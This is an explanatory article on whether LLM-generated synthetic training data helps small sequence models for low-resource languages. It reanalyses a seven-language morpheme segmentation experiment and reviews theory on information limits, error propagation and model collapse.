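# Whether synthetic training data written by language models helps sequence models with little data

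## What synthetic training examples are and how they could help or harm

Synthetic training data is program-generated material used to train a machine learning model, alongside human-made examples or in place of them. The practice is decades old, but large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have made it much easier. A researcher can show such a model a handful of examples of a task and ask for thousands more. This is most appealing where human-made examples are scarcest, as they are for most of the world's roughly 7,000 languages. The output is also hardest to check in those languages, because few people can read it.

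The models that learn from these examples are usually much smaller than the ones that write them. Many are sequence models, which turn one sequence into another (a sentence into its translation, a word into its parts) or label each element of a sequence, such as marking which words in a news story are names. A sequence model learns from pairs of an input and the right output. Researchers call pairs that people wrote or annotated, and that everyone treats as correct, gold data. In training, the software compares the model's output with the gold answer and adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the gold answer slightly more likely next time. Nobody programs in the rules of grammar, so the model has to learn any rules from the pairs.

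### One sentence of Gitksan

*Learning Beyond Limits* (Yang and Nicolai, 2025) gives an example from Gitksan, a language of British Columbia, in the four-line layout that linguists use to document languages.

| Line | Example | What it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling | Ii hahla'lsdi'y goohl IBM | The sentence as written |
| Segmentation | ii hahla'lst-'y goo-hl IBM | Each word split into its parts |
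| Gloss | CCNJ work-1SG.II LOC-CN IBM | A label for each part |
| Translation | And I worked for IBM. | The meaning in English |

The second word has two morphemes, the smallest parts of a word that carry meaning. They are the stem *hahla'lst*, "work", and the ending *-'y*, which marks the first person singular. The labels in the third line are glosses, which use an English word for a stem and an abbreviation for a grammatical morpheme.

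Canonical segmentation splits a word into morphemes and restores each one to its underlying form, so English *happiness* becomes *happy-ness*, not *happi-ness*. *Tackling the Low-resource Challenge for Canonical Segmentation* (Mager, Çetinoğlu and Kann, 2020) gives the example of *collision*, which becomes *collide* plus *ion*. The survey *Morphological Processing of Low-Resource Languages* (2022) breaks the task into two steps, first undoing the spelling change (*manic* to *maniaic*) and then splitting the result (*mania* and *ic*). A sequence model does both at once, reading the word letter by letter and writing out letters and boundary marks.

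Yang and Nicolai had 323 Gitksan words to train on. Suppose that *hahla'lsdi'y* were the only one in which *di* corresponds to an underlying *t*. That word would fit several explanations. The *t* could always change before this ending, it could change only after *s*, or this verb could be irregular. A few more words with the same ending would show which explanation is right, but a set of 323 may well not contain them.

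Making more gold data is slow. *Massively Multilingual Joint Segmentation and Glossing* (Ginn, Tjuatja and colleagues, 2026) describes text in this layout as expensive to create, and its Gitksan training set has 89 sentences. The annotator needs training in linguistics and access to speakers. Texistepec Popoluca, a language of Mexico that Mager and colleagues studied, had one reported native speaker in 2005.

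### A few common forms and a long tail

Small training sets cover less of a language than their size suggests because most words are rare. Word frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, so the second most frequent word appears about half as often as the first, the third about a third as often, and so on. Inflected forms (*walk*, *walks*, *walked*) are skewed in the same way. Kodner (2023), in *Laissez-Faire Analogical Change*, measured what share of a verb's possible forms ever appears in a collection of text. The median verb appears in 40% of its five possible forms in English, 1.67% of 120 in Turkish, and 1.33% of 150 in Finnish, which is two forms in each language.

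Collecting more text does not solve this. Blevins, Milin and Ramscar (2017), in *The Zipfian Paradigm Cell Filling Problem*, drew increasingly large samples of German, extrapolated the trend, and estimated that even an unlimited corpus would not contain every form of every noun. Speakers and models must therefore infer most forms from the ones they have encountered. Kodner, Payne and colleagues (2023), in *Morphological Inflection*, distinguish between inferences that apply a familiar grammatical category to a new word and those that put a familiar word into a category in which it has not yet appeared.

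The skew also affects test scores. In the English word list that Mager and colleagues used, the ending *-ly* accounts for 7.5% of all morphemes, while *-able*, which ranks twelfth, accounts for 0.7%. A model can get many of the available points by learning a short list of common endings, even if it handles rare ones very badly.

### Where extra examples come from

The oldest way to enlarge a small dataset is to alter gold examples by rule. A script swaps a word for a synonym, inserts or deletes words at random, or replaces the letters of a word's stem with random ones but keeps the ending, which is called stem randomisation. These methods need little computation and no language model, but Nadăs, Diosan and Tomescu (2025) point out in *Synthetic Data Generation Using Large Language Models* that such changes often add no truly new linguistic patterns.

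Researchers can instead take real text and have a program supply the missing half of each example. A strong model can label unlabeled sentences, or a translation system can translate real sentences in the target language back into the source language. The errors are then mostly in the generated half.

A large language model, here called the generator, can write both the text and the label of a training example. The sentence may be one that no speaker has produced and no annotator has seen. Its validity, meaning whether it is correct in the language and correctly labeled, depends on the generator and any later checks. The usual procedure has six steps.

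1. Choose seeds. The researcher picks gold examples to show the generator. Kamath and Vajjala (2025), in *Does Synthetic Data Help Named Entity Recognition for Low-Resource Languages?*, draw ten at random for each request. Yang and Nicolai choose words that share a stem, taking them from the words whose spelling changes when morphemes join.
2. Prompt. The seeds go into a written instruction. For Natügu, a language of the Solomon Islands, Yang and Nicolai gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the stem *pr*, "go", some analysed words containing it, and a list of grammatical morphemes such as *nz* and *pe*. They asked for three new words, each combining the stem with two to five of the morphemes.
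3. Parse. A script extracts the items that have the right format and throws the others away. Kamath and Vajjala request 20 items at a time and repeat the cycle 500 times with fresh seeds.
4. Filter. Some teams add a check on content. Anikina, Cegin and colleagues (2025), in *A Rigorous Evaluation of LLM Data Generation Strategies for Low-Resource Languages*, have the generator review its own samples and reject bad ones. *Better as Generators Than Classifiers* (2026) describes the same step, with criteria such as staying in the requested language, plus a manual check of a subset.
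5. Mix. The researcher decides how much synthetic data to add. Yang and Nicolai add 25%, 50% or 75% of the size of the gold set. Anikina and colleagues train on synthetic examples alone and compare the result with training on the same amount of gold data.
6. Train. The downstream model learns from the result and then faces gold test examples that it has not seen.

Parsing catches only malformed output, so a nonexistent word with a neat segmentation and a plausible gloss still passes. Self-review can catch more errors, but a generator that lacks a rule of Natügu when writing examples probably also lacks it when reviewing them.

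### How researchers score the result

Four measures recur in this literature:

- Word accuracy is the share of test words for which the entire output is correct.
- Morpheme F1 balances the share of predicted morphemes that are in the gold answer against the share of gold morphemes that the model found.
- Edit distance counts the single-character changes needed to turn the output into the gold answer, so lower is better.
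- chrF++ scores a translation from 0 to 100 by its overlap with a human one in character sequences of up to six characters, single words and word pairs. In the definition by Popović (2017), in *CHRF++*, recall counts for more than precision.

If a model outputs *happi-ness* when the correct answer is *happy-ness*, its word accuracy on that item is zero, its morpheme F1 is one half, and its edit distance is one. A change to the training set can easily improve one of these measures and worsen another, and all of them average over common and rare items.

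### Why a score might rise

If the downstream model scores higher with synthetic data than without it, there are at least four possible reasons, and more than one can apply at once.

Synthetic examples may carry some of the knowledge that the generator gained from training on far more text than the downstream model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) defines distillation as generating data with a stronger model in order to transfer its capability. Such transfer is plausible for German or Indonesian but much less so for Gitksan, because the generator can only transfer what it has learned. *Text Generation in Low-Resource Languages Using Human-Curated Vocabularies* (Sinanta, Al Kautsar and colleagues, 2026) reports that Wikipedia and the web archive Common Crawl contain text in only about 4% of the world's languages. If transferred knowledge is the cause, gains should be larger in languages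 that the generator has learned well.

A generator that knows nothing about the language may also help by recombining what is in the seeds. For example, the gold data may show one verb with endings A and B and another with only ending A. The generator can then write the second verb with ending B. If the new word is valid, it gives the downstream model evidence that endings combine freely with stems, and perhaps that a spelling change comes from the ending rather than from one odd verb. The Natügu prompt is designed to produce such combinations. The gain should appear on unseen combinations of familiar parts but not on unfamiliar stems, because, as Yang and Nicolai note, their method cannot create new stems.

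Synthetic examples may instead only give the model more practice on common patterns. The generator reproduces the most common endings in its seed examples, the downstream model becomes more reliable on them, and the score rises because they are also common in the test set. This frequent-pattern gain is useful, since a linguist with a thousand words to segment saves time on every common word the model gets right, but the model handles rare forms no better than before. Yang and Nicolai say they cannot tell whether their own improvements reflect better generalisation or more exposure to frequent patterns.

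Finally, the content of the examples may hardly matter. A model that trains on 320 gold words in batches of 32 updates its weights ten times per pass. Adding 320 synthetic words raises that to twenty, so an experimenter who keeps the number of passes fixed inadvertently doubles the training. *Mitigating Data Scarcity for Low-Resource Discourse Classification* (2026) acknowledges that its larger synthetic training runs also used more updates, so its comparison does not isolate the effect of the data. Noise can also help by making it harder for a model to memorise a tiny dataset letter by letter. If extra updates or noise cause a gain, nonsense examples should produce much of it too.

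### What could go wrong

One danger is hallucinated structure, meaning forms, boundaries, labels or rules that the language does not have. Mager and colleagues sort the mistakes of segmentation models into types that also apply to generators. A generator may split one morpheme into several, miss a boundary, fail to restore a changed spelling, or "restore" one that never changed. When such mistakes enter the training data, the downstream model learns to reproduce them as correct answers. A generator may also drift into a larger neighbouring language, as Sinanta and colleagues warn, and fill the training set with the wrong vocabulary.

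The other danger is that synthetic data, even when every example is valid, narrows the training distribution by making common patterns more common. Language models tend to use a less varied vocabulary than people do, and Nadăs and colleagues note that a generator with only a few examples in its prompt may repeat their patterns. If 3 of 300 gold words contain some rare ending and the generator adds 300 words without it, the ending's share of the training data falls from 1% to 0.5%, and the downstream model is likely to predict it less often.

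Putting dictionary words in the prompt forces the generator to vary its output, but drawing those words evenly would give rare words too much weight and function words too little. Sinanta and colleagues therefore sample the words by estimated frequency. Many of their languages have no reliable word counts, so they give each word the frequency of its English equivalent.

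## The morpheme segmentation experiment and what its scores leave undecided

Yang and Nicolai, whose Gitksan and Natügu examples appear above, tested whether synthetic data helps with canonical segmentation in seven languages. When they added words written by GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to the gold training data, average word accuracy rose from 66.59% to 67.82%. More than half of this small gain comes from five words in one language. An ablation in their appendix, which reran the experiment with one component removed, supports synthetic data more strongly than the main results do, but it also has problems.

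### The data, the model and the prompt

The words come from a 2023 automatic glossing competition run by SIGMORPHON, a research group for computational morphology. The languages are Gitksan, Natügu, Lezgi and Tsez (both from the Caucasus), Arapaho (United States), Uspanteko (Guatemala) and Nyangbo (Ghana). Yang and Nicolai collected the unique words of each language and split them about 6:2:2 into training, development and test sets. Each test word is therefore new to the model, but its stem and endings may well occur in the training set.

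In *TAMS*, Rice, Marashian and colleagues (2024) tried to improve segmentation by also giving the model the English translation of each sentence. The experiment reused their data split for Arapaho, Lezgi and Tsez.

The downstream model is a small transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models. It has one encoder, which reads the word letter by letter and turns it into an internal representation, and two decoders that write outputs from that representation. Given *hahla'lsdi'y*, one decoder should write the segmentation *hahla'lst-'y* and the other the gloss *work-1SG.II*. Training minimises a weighted sum of their errors:

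L_total = λ · L_segmentation + (1 − λ) · L_gloss

Yang and Nicolai tuned λ between 0.8 and 1, so segmentation errors count at least four times as much as gloss errors. Predicting glosses is meant to help the encoder find the ending *-'y* more reliably, because the encoder must also supply the information that the word is first person singular. Linguists usually write the glosses anyway, so this training signal requires no extra annotation.

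Prompts like the Natügu one above produced the synthetic words, each with a segmentation and a gloss. Yang and Nicolai added synthetic words equal to 25%, 50% or 75% of the gold set, which is roughly 81, 162 or 242 words for Gitksan and up to 12,500 for Arapaho.

### Accuracy by language

The table gives word accuracy in percent for the model that predicts segments and glosses together. The last column, like the word counts and significance calculations below, is worked out from the published figures and does not appear in the paper.

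| Language | Gold training words | Test words | No synthetic data | +25% | +50% | +75% | Change from none to 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gitksan | 323 | 109 | 52.29 | 52.29 | 52.29 | 56.88 | +4.59 |
| Lezgi | 1,236 | 412 | 48.54 | 49.27 | 49.51 | 48.82 | +0.28 |
| Nyangbo | 1,499 | 501 | 79.84 | 80.21 | 80.84 | 81.24 | +1.40 |
| Natügu | 1,953 | 652 | 68.87 | 69.02 | 67.02 | 68.71 | −0.16 |
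| Tsez | 3,558 | 445 | 82.51 | 80.41 | 81.64 | 81.32 | −1.19 |
| Uspanteko | 7,033 | 2,344 | 56.12 | 57.10 | 56.89 | 58.29 | +2.17 |
| Arapaho | 16,666 | 9,849 | 78.01 | 78.14 | 78.41 | 79.50 | +1.49 |
| Average | | | 66.59 | 66.63 | 66.66 | 67.82 | +1.23 |

The average score barely changes until the synthetic share reaches 75%, the largest share Yang and Nicolai tried. It might keep rising at higher shares, or the gain at 75% might have been due to chance.

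The other two measures follow a similar pattern. Average morpheme F1 rises from 81.35 to 81.65, drops to 80.76 at 50%, and ends at 81.96. Edit distance at 75% is lower than without synthetic data in every language except Tsez. In Natügu, the total falls from 373 to 333 characters even though the model gets one fewer word entirely right, so its wrong answers are closer to the correct ones. Word accuracy doesn't capture this improvement, which could still save a linguist some correcting.

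The Tsez sizes in the table are probably wrong. The table lists 445 test words, but Rice and colleagues had 10,952 Tsez words, with 6,572 for training, which leaves about 2,190 for testing. Yang and Nicolai report 82.51% accuracy for Tsez and a total edit distance of 698. If there were 445 test words, 78 would be wrong by an average of nine characters each, whereas 2,190 test words would give a far more believable average of under two characters. The 445 may be a count of sentences, since Ginn and colleagues list 442 sentences in their own Tsez test set. With 2,190 test words, a loss of 1.19 points represents about 26 words, not five.

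### Five Gitksan words

Yang and Nicolai conclude that synthetic data is most beneficial when data is extremely scarce. Gitksan seems to support this best, since it has the least gold data and the biggest gain, but its test set has only 109 words. Accuracies of 52.29% and 56.88% on that set correspond to 57 and 62 correct words.

Those five words have a large effect on the average because each language counts equally, whatever its test set size. The seven changes add up to 8.58 points, of which Gitksan contributes 4.59, or 53%. The other six languages gain 0.67 points on average.

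An exact paired test can show whether a net gain of five words is enough to rule out luck. The test ignores words that both models get right or both get wrong. It treats each remaining word as a fair coin toss and computes the probability of a result at least as lopsided as the real one. In the most favourable case, the synthetic data fixed five words and broke none. Five tosses all land on the same side with probability 2 × (1/2)⁵, so p = 0.0625, which is above the customary threshold of 0.05. If the synthetic data had fixed eight words and broken three, the net gain would be the same but p would be about 0.23.

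The gain could still be real despite failing this test, because a test set of 109 words is too small to detect most improvements a linguist would care about.

Training adds more uncertainty because a neural network starts from random numbers and sees its examples in random order, so two runs on identical data end with somewhat different scores. Yang and Nicolai report no repeated runs. Rice and colleagues trained each of their models on five random subsets of the gold data. For their baseline, the standard deviation of accuracy was between 1.3 and 2.2 points with 100 training words and between 0.9 and 2.2 with 500. Gitksan's 323 words fall between those sizes. The comparison is rough because changing the training words adds variation that a rerun would not. Still, the difference between two single runs varies more than either run does, and a gap of 4.59 points is not far outside that range.

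The number of training updates may differ too. Yang and Nicolai trained for 150 to 300 passes with a batch size of 400. If that figure counts words, the gold Gitksan set fits into one update per pass, while every enlarged set needs two. But extra updates alone don't explain the Gitksan result well, because the sets with 25% and 50% synthetic data would also have had them, and the model still got 57 words right with each.

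### Firmer gains where gold data is plentiful

Arapaho and Uspanteko have the largest gold training sets in the experiment and provide better evidence. The Arapaho gain is about 147 words out of 9,849. Even in the least favourable case, where the two models never got the same word wrong, a paired test would give p of about 0.02. The Uspanteko gain is about 51 words out of 2,344. It passes the same test if there were fewer than about 670 words that one model got right and the other got wrong, which seems likely for two models that share most of their training data.

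These calculations account only for chance in the choice of test words. They cannot rule out a lucky training run, and the Arapaho gain of 1.49 points is about as large as the standard deviation that Rice and colleagues found for that language with 500 training words. Variation should be smaller with 16,666 words, but nobody has published the standard deviation for that size.

The results across languages fit poorly with the view that synthetic data helps most where gold data is scarcest. Lezgi, with the second-smallest training set, gains about one word at 75%. Uspanteko, with the second-largest, gains more than any language except Gitksan. One possible explanation is that a larger gold set gives GPT-4o more attested words for each stem and a fuller list of endings, so it produces better synthetic data. Another is that a larger test set contains more common patterns, on which extra training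 helps.

More gold data would probably help far more than synthetic data, at least at the start of a project. In the experiments by Rice and colleagues, doubling the gold set from 250 to 500 words raised the baseline's average accuracy across Arapaho, Lezgi and Tsez from 30.02% to 41.07%.

### How much joint glossing contributes

Predicting glosses alongside segments seems to help about three times as much as synthetic data does. Yang and Nicolai report an average accuracy of 62.95% for a baseline that only segments and 66.59% for the joint model. Accuracy on Arapaho rises from 67.08% to 78.01%, which accounts for 43% of the total improvement.

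Yang and Nicolai describe their baseline as a transformer with a single decoder, but for Arapaho, Lezgi and Tsez its scores match those of Rice and colleagues exactly on all three measures. Those scores came from a pointer-generator LSTM, an older type of network that processes a word one letter at a time and can copy letters straight into its output. In these three languages, the joint model therefore differs from the baseline in architecture as well as task, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the task.

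The architecture may account for most of the difference on Arapaho. A segmentation-only transformer with 25% synthetic data scores 78.17%, practically the same as the joint model without synthetic data. Yang and Nicolai also tried several values of λ on Lezgi. At λ = 1 the gloss errors have no weight, so the model learns only to segment, and it still reaches 48.04%. The best setting, λ = 0.9, reaches 48.54%, while the baseline scores 44.66%. Glossing therefore accounts for half a point, or about two words, of the nearly four-point gain.

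In the remaining four languages there is no sign of a change in architecture, and joint glossing adds 2.71 points on average. It raises the scores for Natügu and Gitksan by about five points each and for Uspanteko by one, and slightly lowers the score for Nyangbo.

Ginn and colleagues later ran a cleaner comparison using ByT5, a pretrained model that reads text byte by byte. For each of nine languages, they trained either separate models for segmentation and glossing or one model for both. Average segmentation F1 was 0.812 for the separate models and 0.820 for the joint models. Joint training raised the score for seven languages, left Ainu's unchanged, and lowered Gitksan's from 0.191 to 0.152. Their task differs, since they segment whole sentences and mix underlying with surface spellings, but the result suggests that joint glossing does help, usually by a small amount. Gitksan's score rose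 to 0.595 when they trained a single model on gold examples from about 2,000 languages.

### Synthetic data without glosses

In the appendix, Yang and Nicolai add the same synthetic data to a model that only segments. With 75% synthetic data, this model averages 67.87% on whole words across the seven languages, against 67.82% for the joint model, so glossing does not improve whole-word results once the synthetic data is added. The joint model still has a higher morpheme F1, at 81.96 against 80.26.

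The four languages without the architecture problem allow a fairer comparison. The table shows their word accuracy with each ingredient alone, with both, and with neither. All results with synthetic data are for the 75% setting.

| Language | Neither | Glosses only | Synthetic data only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gitksan | 47.71 | 52.29 | 55.05 | 56.88 |
| Natügu | 63.04 | 68.87 | 72.47 | 68.71 |
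| Nyangbo | 80.48 | 79.84 | 80.24 | 81.24 |
| Uspanteko | 55.05 | 56.12 | 59.87 | 58.29 |
| Average | 61.57 | 64.28 | 66.91 | 66.28 |

Synthetic data alone adds 5.34 points, about twice as much as glossing alone. The Natügu gain is about 61 words out of 652, too many to attribute to the choice of test words. This is the best evidence in the paper that GPT-4o's words help, and it contradicts the claim in Yang and Nicolai's summary that synthetic data brings larger gains in the joint model.

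However, combining glossing with synthetic data does not combine their gains. In Natügu, glossing alone improves the score by nearly six points and synthetic data alone by more than nine, but the two together improve it by less than six. If both help mainly by keeping a small model from memorising its training words, then adding one to the other would help little, and the gain from synthetic data would be little evidence of whether GPT-4o's Natügu is any good. Variation between single training runs could also produce this pattern.

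The ablation figures contain some errors as well. At 50% synthetic data, the two models have identical Natügu results on accuracy, F1 and edit distance, which suggests that someone copied one set over the other. Two accuracy figures for the segmentation-only model, 53.96% for Gitksan at 25% and 72.47% for Natügu at 75%, do not correspond to any whole number of test words. The Natügu discrepancy is less than a tenth of a point and hardly affects a gain of nine points. But it affects the best result in the table, so a rerun would be worthwhile before relying on that result.

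Tsez scores fall in all six comparisons, with and without glosses. The change of architecture could explain the drop for the segmentation-only model, but the joint model is a transformer both before and after, and it still loses between 0.9 and 2.1 points. Yang and Nicolai suggest that high-scoring languages are hard to improve further, but that would explain a flat score better than a falling one. Tsez has around 250 possible combinations of case suffixes, according to Rice and colleagues, so GPT-4o has many chances to combine them wrongly.

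### Whether the prompt teaches sound changes

Yang and Nicolai argue that large language models can learn sound changes from a few examples in a prompt, without written rules, and reproduce them in new words. Their method selects only words in which a change occurs and groups them by stem, so the prompt shows GPT-4o how the same stem behaves before different endings. Further examples of a rare change could then help the downstream model learn that the change is regular.

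This works only if GPT-4o applies the change correctly when it writes the new word. Given the Gitksan parts *hahla'lst* and *-'y*, it should write *hahla'lsdi'y*. If it joined them into *hahla'lst'y*, the training pair would still look orderly, and the downstream model would learn that the *t* stays as it is. Yang and Nicolai say that language models "excel at this task", but they do not report how often GPT-4o got the changes right.

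The Natügu prompt in the paper's appendix gives some reason for doubt. Its worked example gives *prtrp* two segments, *prtr-mq*, but three gloss labels, *go-GDIR.IN-PDIR.HITHER*. The stem is *pr*, so a boundary after it is probably missing. The prompt also includes an instruction to combine morphemes at random, but no rules for their order or for which can occur together. GPT-4o would have to infer those rules from the handful of words that share the stem.

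The prompt ends with a reminder that "canonical segmentation will have character change". Many words in these languages have no such changes, so the instruction may lead GPT-4o to add false ones. Yang and Nicolai found that their baseline already made too many changes, "restoring" spellings that were already correct. They credit joint glossing with reducing this error, but synthetic data in which nearly every word has a change could increase it again.

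The published scores combine test words with and without a spelling change. Separate scores would help settle whether the prompt teaches sound changes. If it does, the gain should be concentrated in the words with a spelling change, and false restorations should not increase in the others.

Researchers can also test the generator directly. *Evaluating Morphological Compositional Generalization in Large Language Models* (2024) gives models a Turkish or Finnish root and a list of affixes, sometimes out of order, and asks for the finished word. For example, given *kal*, *an* and *lar*, the model should produce *kalanlar*. Yang and Nicolai could have run the same test for Natügu without new annotation, because their development set had 651 gold words that were not in the prompt.

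### What Yang and Nicolai concede

They are more cautious in their limitations section than in their conclusions. They describe the synthetic examples as diverse and linguistically plausible in the results, but in the limitations they call the examples' validity uncertain and acknowledge that GPT-4o may have produced segmentations that do not fit the language. They did not analyze errors in detail. They also warn that someone could pass off invented forms as genuine records of a language, which is a serious risk where few speakers remain to object.

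Yang and Nicolai cannot rule out that the gain came only from frequent patterns. This is a considerable gap because they added synthetic data to address the tendency of models with little training data to overfit frequent character sequences. The synthetic data might have reduced or increased this overfitting, and average accuracy could rise in either case. The method also cannot create new stems, so it does not directly help with test words whose stems are missing from the training set. Yang and Nicolai do not say how many test words have such stems, and they do not mention removing synthetic words that match test words.

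Yang and Nicolai could have measured what GPT-4o contributes beyond simpler synthetic data by also testing the same number of added words with randomised stems. Both had worked with Oliver, Forbes and colleagues (2022) on a database of Gitksan word forms, using stem randomisation to train a model that fills its gaps. The gains were large and involved no language model, though the task was inflection rather than segmentation.

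No one appears to have directly replicated the synthetic-data result. The closest later work on the same languages is *Is linguistically-motivated data augmentation worth it?* (Groshan, Ginn and Palmer, 2025). They altered Uspanteko and Arapaho sentences by rule to create training data for translation and glossing, and ran each setting three times with a fixed number of training steps. Most of their methods lowered scores, but inserting random words raised them.

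## Theory of training on invented examples

Yang and Nicolai's scores do not show whether the downstream model learned anything new about the seven languages from GPT-4o's words. Theory cannot settle that either, but it sets an upper limit on what a generator can add and predicts which of the generator's mistakes a downstream model will copy. Much of the theory concerns models trained repeatedly on their own output, and only some of it applies to a single round of data like Yang and Nicolai's.

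### What a generator can add

The usual starting point is the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, which Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, apply to synthetic data. Let X be the thing to learn (here, the rules of Gitksan), D the gold data and Z the trained model. Mutual information, written I(X;Z), measures in bits how much Z reveals about X. If everything that went into Z came from D or from random numbers, then

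I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;D)

No rewriting, recombining or sampling between D and Z can raise the right-hand side. A generator that was not trained on any Gitksan and is given only the seed examples is one more step between D and Z. Even ten thousand words of its output would contain no fact about Gitksan that was not already in the seeds.

A generator that has learned something about the language elsewhere raises the ceiling. Li and colleagues call any such outside source a signal, S, and the bound becomes

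I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;D) + I(X;S|D)

The last term is the information S provides about X beyond what D already provides. This term is very large for German. However, not everything the generator has learned reaches the trained model. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of Synthetic Data in LLM Post-Training*, a 2024 paper, traces information from the prompted generator through its output to the trained model, and some of it can be lost at each step.

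For Gitksan, S probably consists mostly of general knowledge about languages. GPT-4o was trained on many languages in which an ending attaches to almost any verb, and many in which *t* becomes *d* next to a vowel. It can only assume that Gitksan follows the same patterns. These assumptions help if they are right more often than not, which they may be, but the generator cannot recognise an exception that the seeds don't show, just as someone who knew only the English words *walk*, *walked*, *jump*, *jumped* and *go* would reasonably write *goed*.

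### Why the ceiling says little about scores

The inequality limits how much a model could learn from its data, and small models usually learn much less than that. The 323 Gitksan training words may contain enough evidence to infer a sound change, even if the downstream model fails to learn it. If GPT-4o finds the sound change and writes thirty more words that follow it, the total information does not grow, but the sound change becomes easier to learn.

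Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, trace the problem to the theorem's assumption that the learner has unlimited computing power. Their main example is AlphaZero, a program that became superhuman at chess by playing against itself. The game's rules and the training procedure take up very little space, so in the classical sense AlphaZero learned almost nothing.

They also trained language models to predict the behaviour of cellular automata, which are rows of black and white cells that change step by step under a simple rule. Of three rules of equal length, the models mastered one almost immediately, made no progress on another, and kept finding more structure in the third as training went on. Applying a short rule repeatedly can therefore produce data with a lot to learn from, but it can also produce noise.

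*A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) made the same point earlier about BERT, a pretrained language model. It observes that BERT turns a sentence into numbers that contain no more information than the sentence itself but are much more useful to other models. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) states that extra computation can make more of the available information usable but can't increase the total.

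Mutual information also doesn't measure whether a signal is correct. If a generator always swapped two endings, anyone who knew about the swap could work out exactly where each ending belongs. A downstream model is trained without that information, so it would learn the endings the wrong way round.

### A rare affix in a mixed training set

Unless someone weights or marks the examples, the downstream model trains on gold and synthetic data as a single pool. In *A Tale of Tails*, Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) study a simple learner that estimates the probability of each answer as the share of times it follows a given context in the training data. Standard training pushes a neural network towards the same result, because the training error is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the frequencies in the pool.

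In a hypothetical case, a rare affix appears four times in the gold data, always in its correct form, A. The generator adds 12 examples, three with A and nine with the same wrong form, B, so the pool now has seven As and nine Bs. The model gives B a probability of 9/16 and, since it outputs the most likely answer, gets the affix wrong every time. The table compares this case with some variations.

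| Training data | Count for A | Count for the commonest wrong form | Form the model learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 gold examples only | 4 | 0 | A |
| Plus 12 synthetic, nine with the same error | 7 | 9 | B |
| Plus 12 synthetic, nine with different errors | 7 | 1 | A |
| Nine with the same error, each synthetic example counting half | 5.5 | 4.5 | A |
| Nine with the same error, but 40 gold examples | 43 | 9 | A |

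In every row with synthetic data, 75% of the synthetic examples are wrong, so the overall error rate is a poor predictor of the damage. The damage depends on whether the errors are consistent with each other and how much gold data there is to counteract them.

Weighting helps because it restores the influence of the gold examples. If each synthetic example counts as w of a gold one, A wins when 4 + 3w > 9w, which means w must be below 2/3. More generally, if there are g gold examples, and a of the synthetic examples are correct while b contain the most common error, A wins when w(b − a) < g. If the generator writes the correct form at least as often as any single wrong one, A wins at every weight. Otherwise, the upper limit on w shrinks with g, which is small for rare patterns by definition.

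Generators are likely to repeat their errors on these patterns. A model that hasn't learned *oxen* will keep writing *oxes*, rather than inventing a new plural each time, because *oxes* follows the common rule.

Counting is a simplification, since a neural network also generalises from one word to another. Nine different errors could still do harm if they shared a feature, such as a missing spelling change. Li and colleagues had a similar problem when they trained a model to judge solutions in mathematics, code and logic. All the correct solutions in its training data came from one family of models and all the incorrect ones from another, so the judge learned to tell them apart by length and style. Its accuracy on a balanced test set levelled off and did not improve further until they mixed the sources.

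### Random errors and wrong rules

The difference between scattered and repeated errors also appears in a more general theory. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, analyse linear regression, in which a model predicts a number from a weighted sum of input features. With many more examples than features, the error on real test data is approximately

error ≈ σ²d/n + p²c²

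Here d is the number of features, n is the total number of training examples, and σ² is the amount of random noise in the labels. The share of synthetic data is p, and c² measures how far the generator's labelling rule is from the true one. More data shrinks the first term because random errors cancel out. The second term, which comes from the generator's wrong rule, doesn't depend on n, so adding data doesn't reduce it if the share of synthetic examples stays the same.

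The formula also gives a reason to expect the largest benefit where gold data is scarcest. If σ² is 1 and d is 10, the error with 100 gold examples is about 0.1. Adding 100 synthetic examples halves the first term to 0.05 but adds c²/4, so it helps if c² is below 0.2. With 1,000 gold and 1,000 synthetic examples, c² has to be below 0.02. Synthetic data can therefore help the smaller dataset even when the generator's c² is ten times larger. In practice, though, a generator with fewer seeds probably also has a larger c².

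Dohmatob and colleagues also found that when real data is plentiful and the synthetic data follows a wrong rule, the best weight for the synthetic examples approaches zero. In one of their simulations, with 10,000 real examples and 100 features, the best choice was to discard the synthetic data.

Li and colleagues report evidence from language models that random noise does less harm. They had a model score 1,000 responses against a list of requirements, 16 times each. Only 24% of the responses got the same verdict on every requirement in all 16 runs. Training with these inconsistent scores still worked well, which they attribute to the errors varying in direction. The training used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's own attempts, so the result supports the principle more than any prediction about word segmentation.

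### Models that train on their own output

The best-known warning about synthetic data concerns training successive models on it. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) define model collapse as a process in which the output of each generation of models pollutes the training data of the next. Rare events disappear from the output first. Later, the output loses most of its variety and bears little resemblance to the original data.

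Training on generated text has three sources of error: a finite sample, a model too simple to represent the data, and imperfect training. A finite sample alone can cause rare word endings to be lost. If an ending appears in a share q of all words, a sample of M words misses it with probability (1 − q)^M. A sample of 300 words therefore has a 74% chance of missing an ending that appears in 0.1% of words. A generator trained only on a sample without the ending will never write it, and neither will a model trained only on that generator's output.

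In their main experiment, Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia text. They then trained each new generation of the model on text generated by the previous one. Performance on real text got worse, and later generations produced some text that the original model would never have produced. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, the decline was minor.

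Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, replied that people rarely throw away their real data. In a linear model, they compared replacing the data in every round with keeping everything and adding to it. With replacement, the error after n rounds is n times the error of the first model. With accumulation, the multiplier is

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. After ten rounds the error is ten times the original in one case and 1.55 times in the other. Small language models that they trained on children's stories behaved similarly: test loss rose with replacement and stayed level or fell with accumulation.

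Even when training avoids collapse, synthetic data can increase the error. In the same formula, the first batch of synthetic data raises the error by 25%. The generator in this model has learned only from the real data, so its output adds noise and no new knowledge, as the information argument would suggest.

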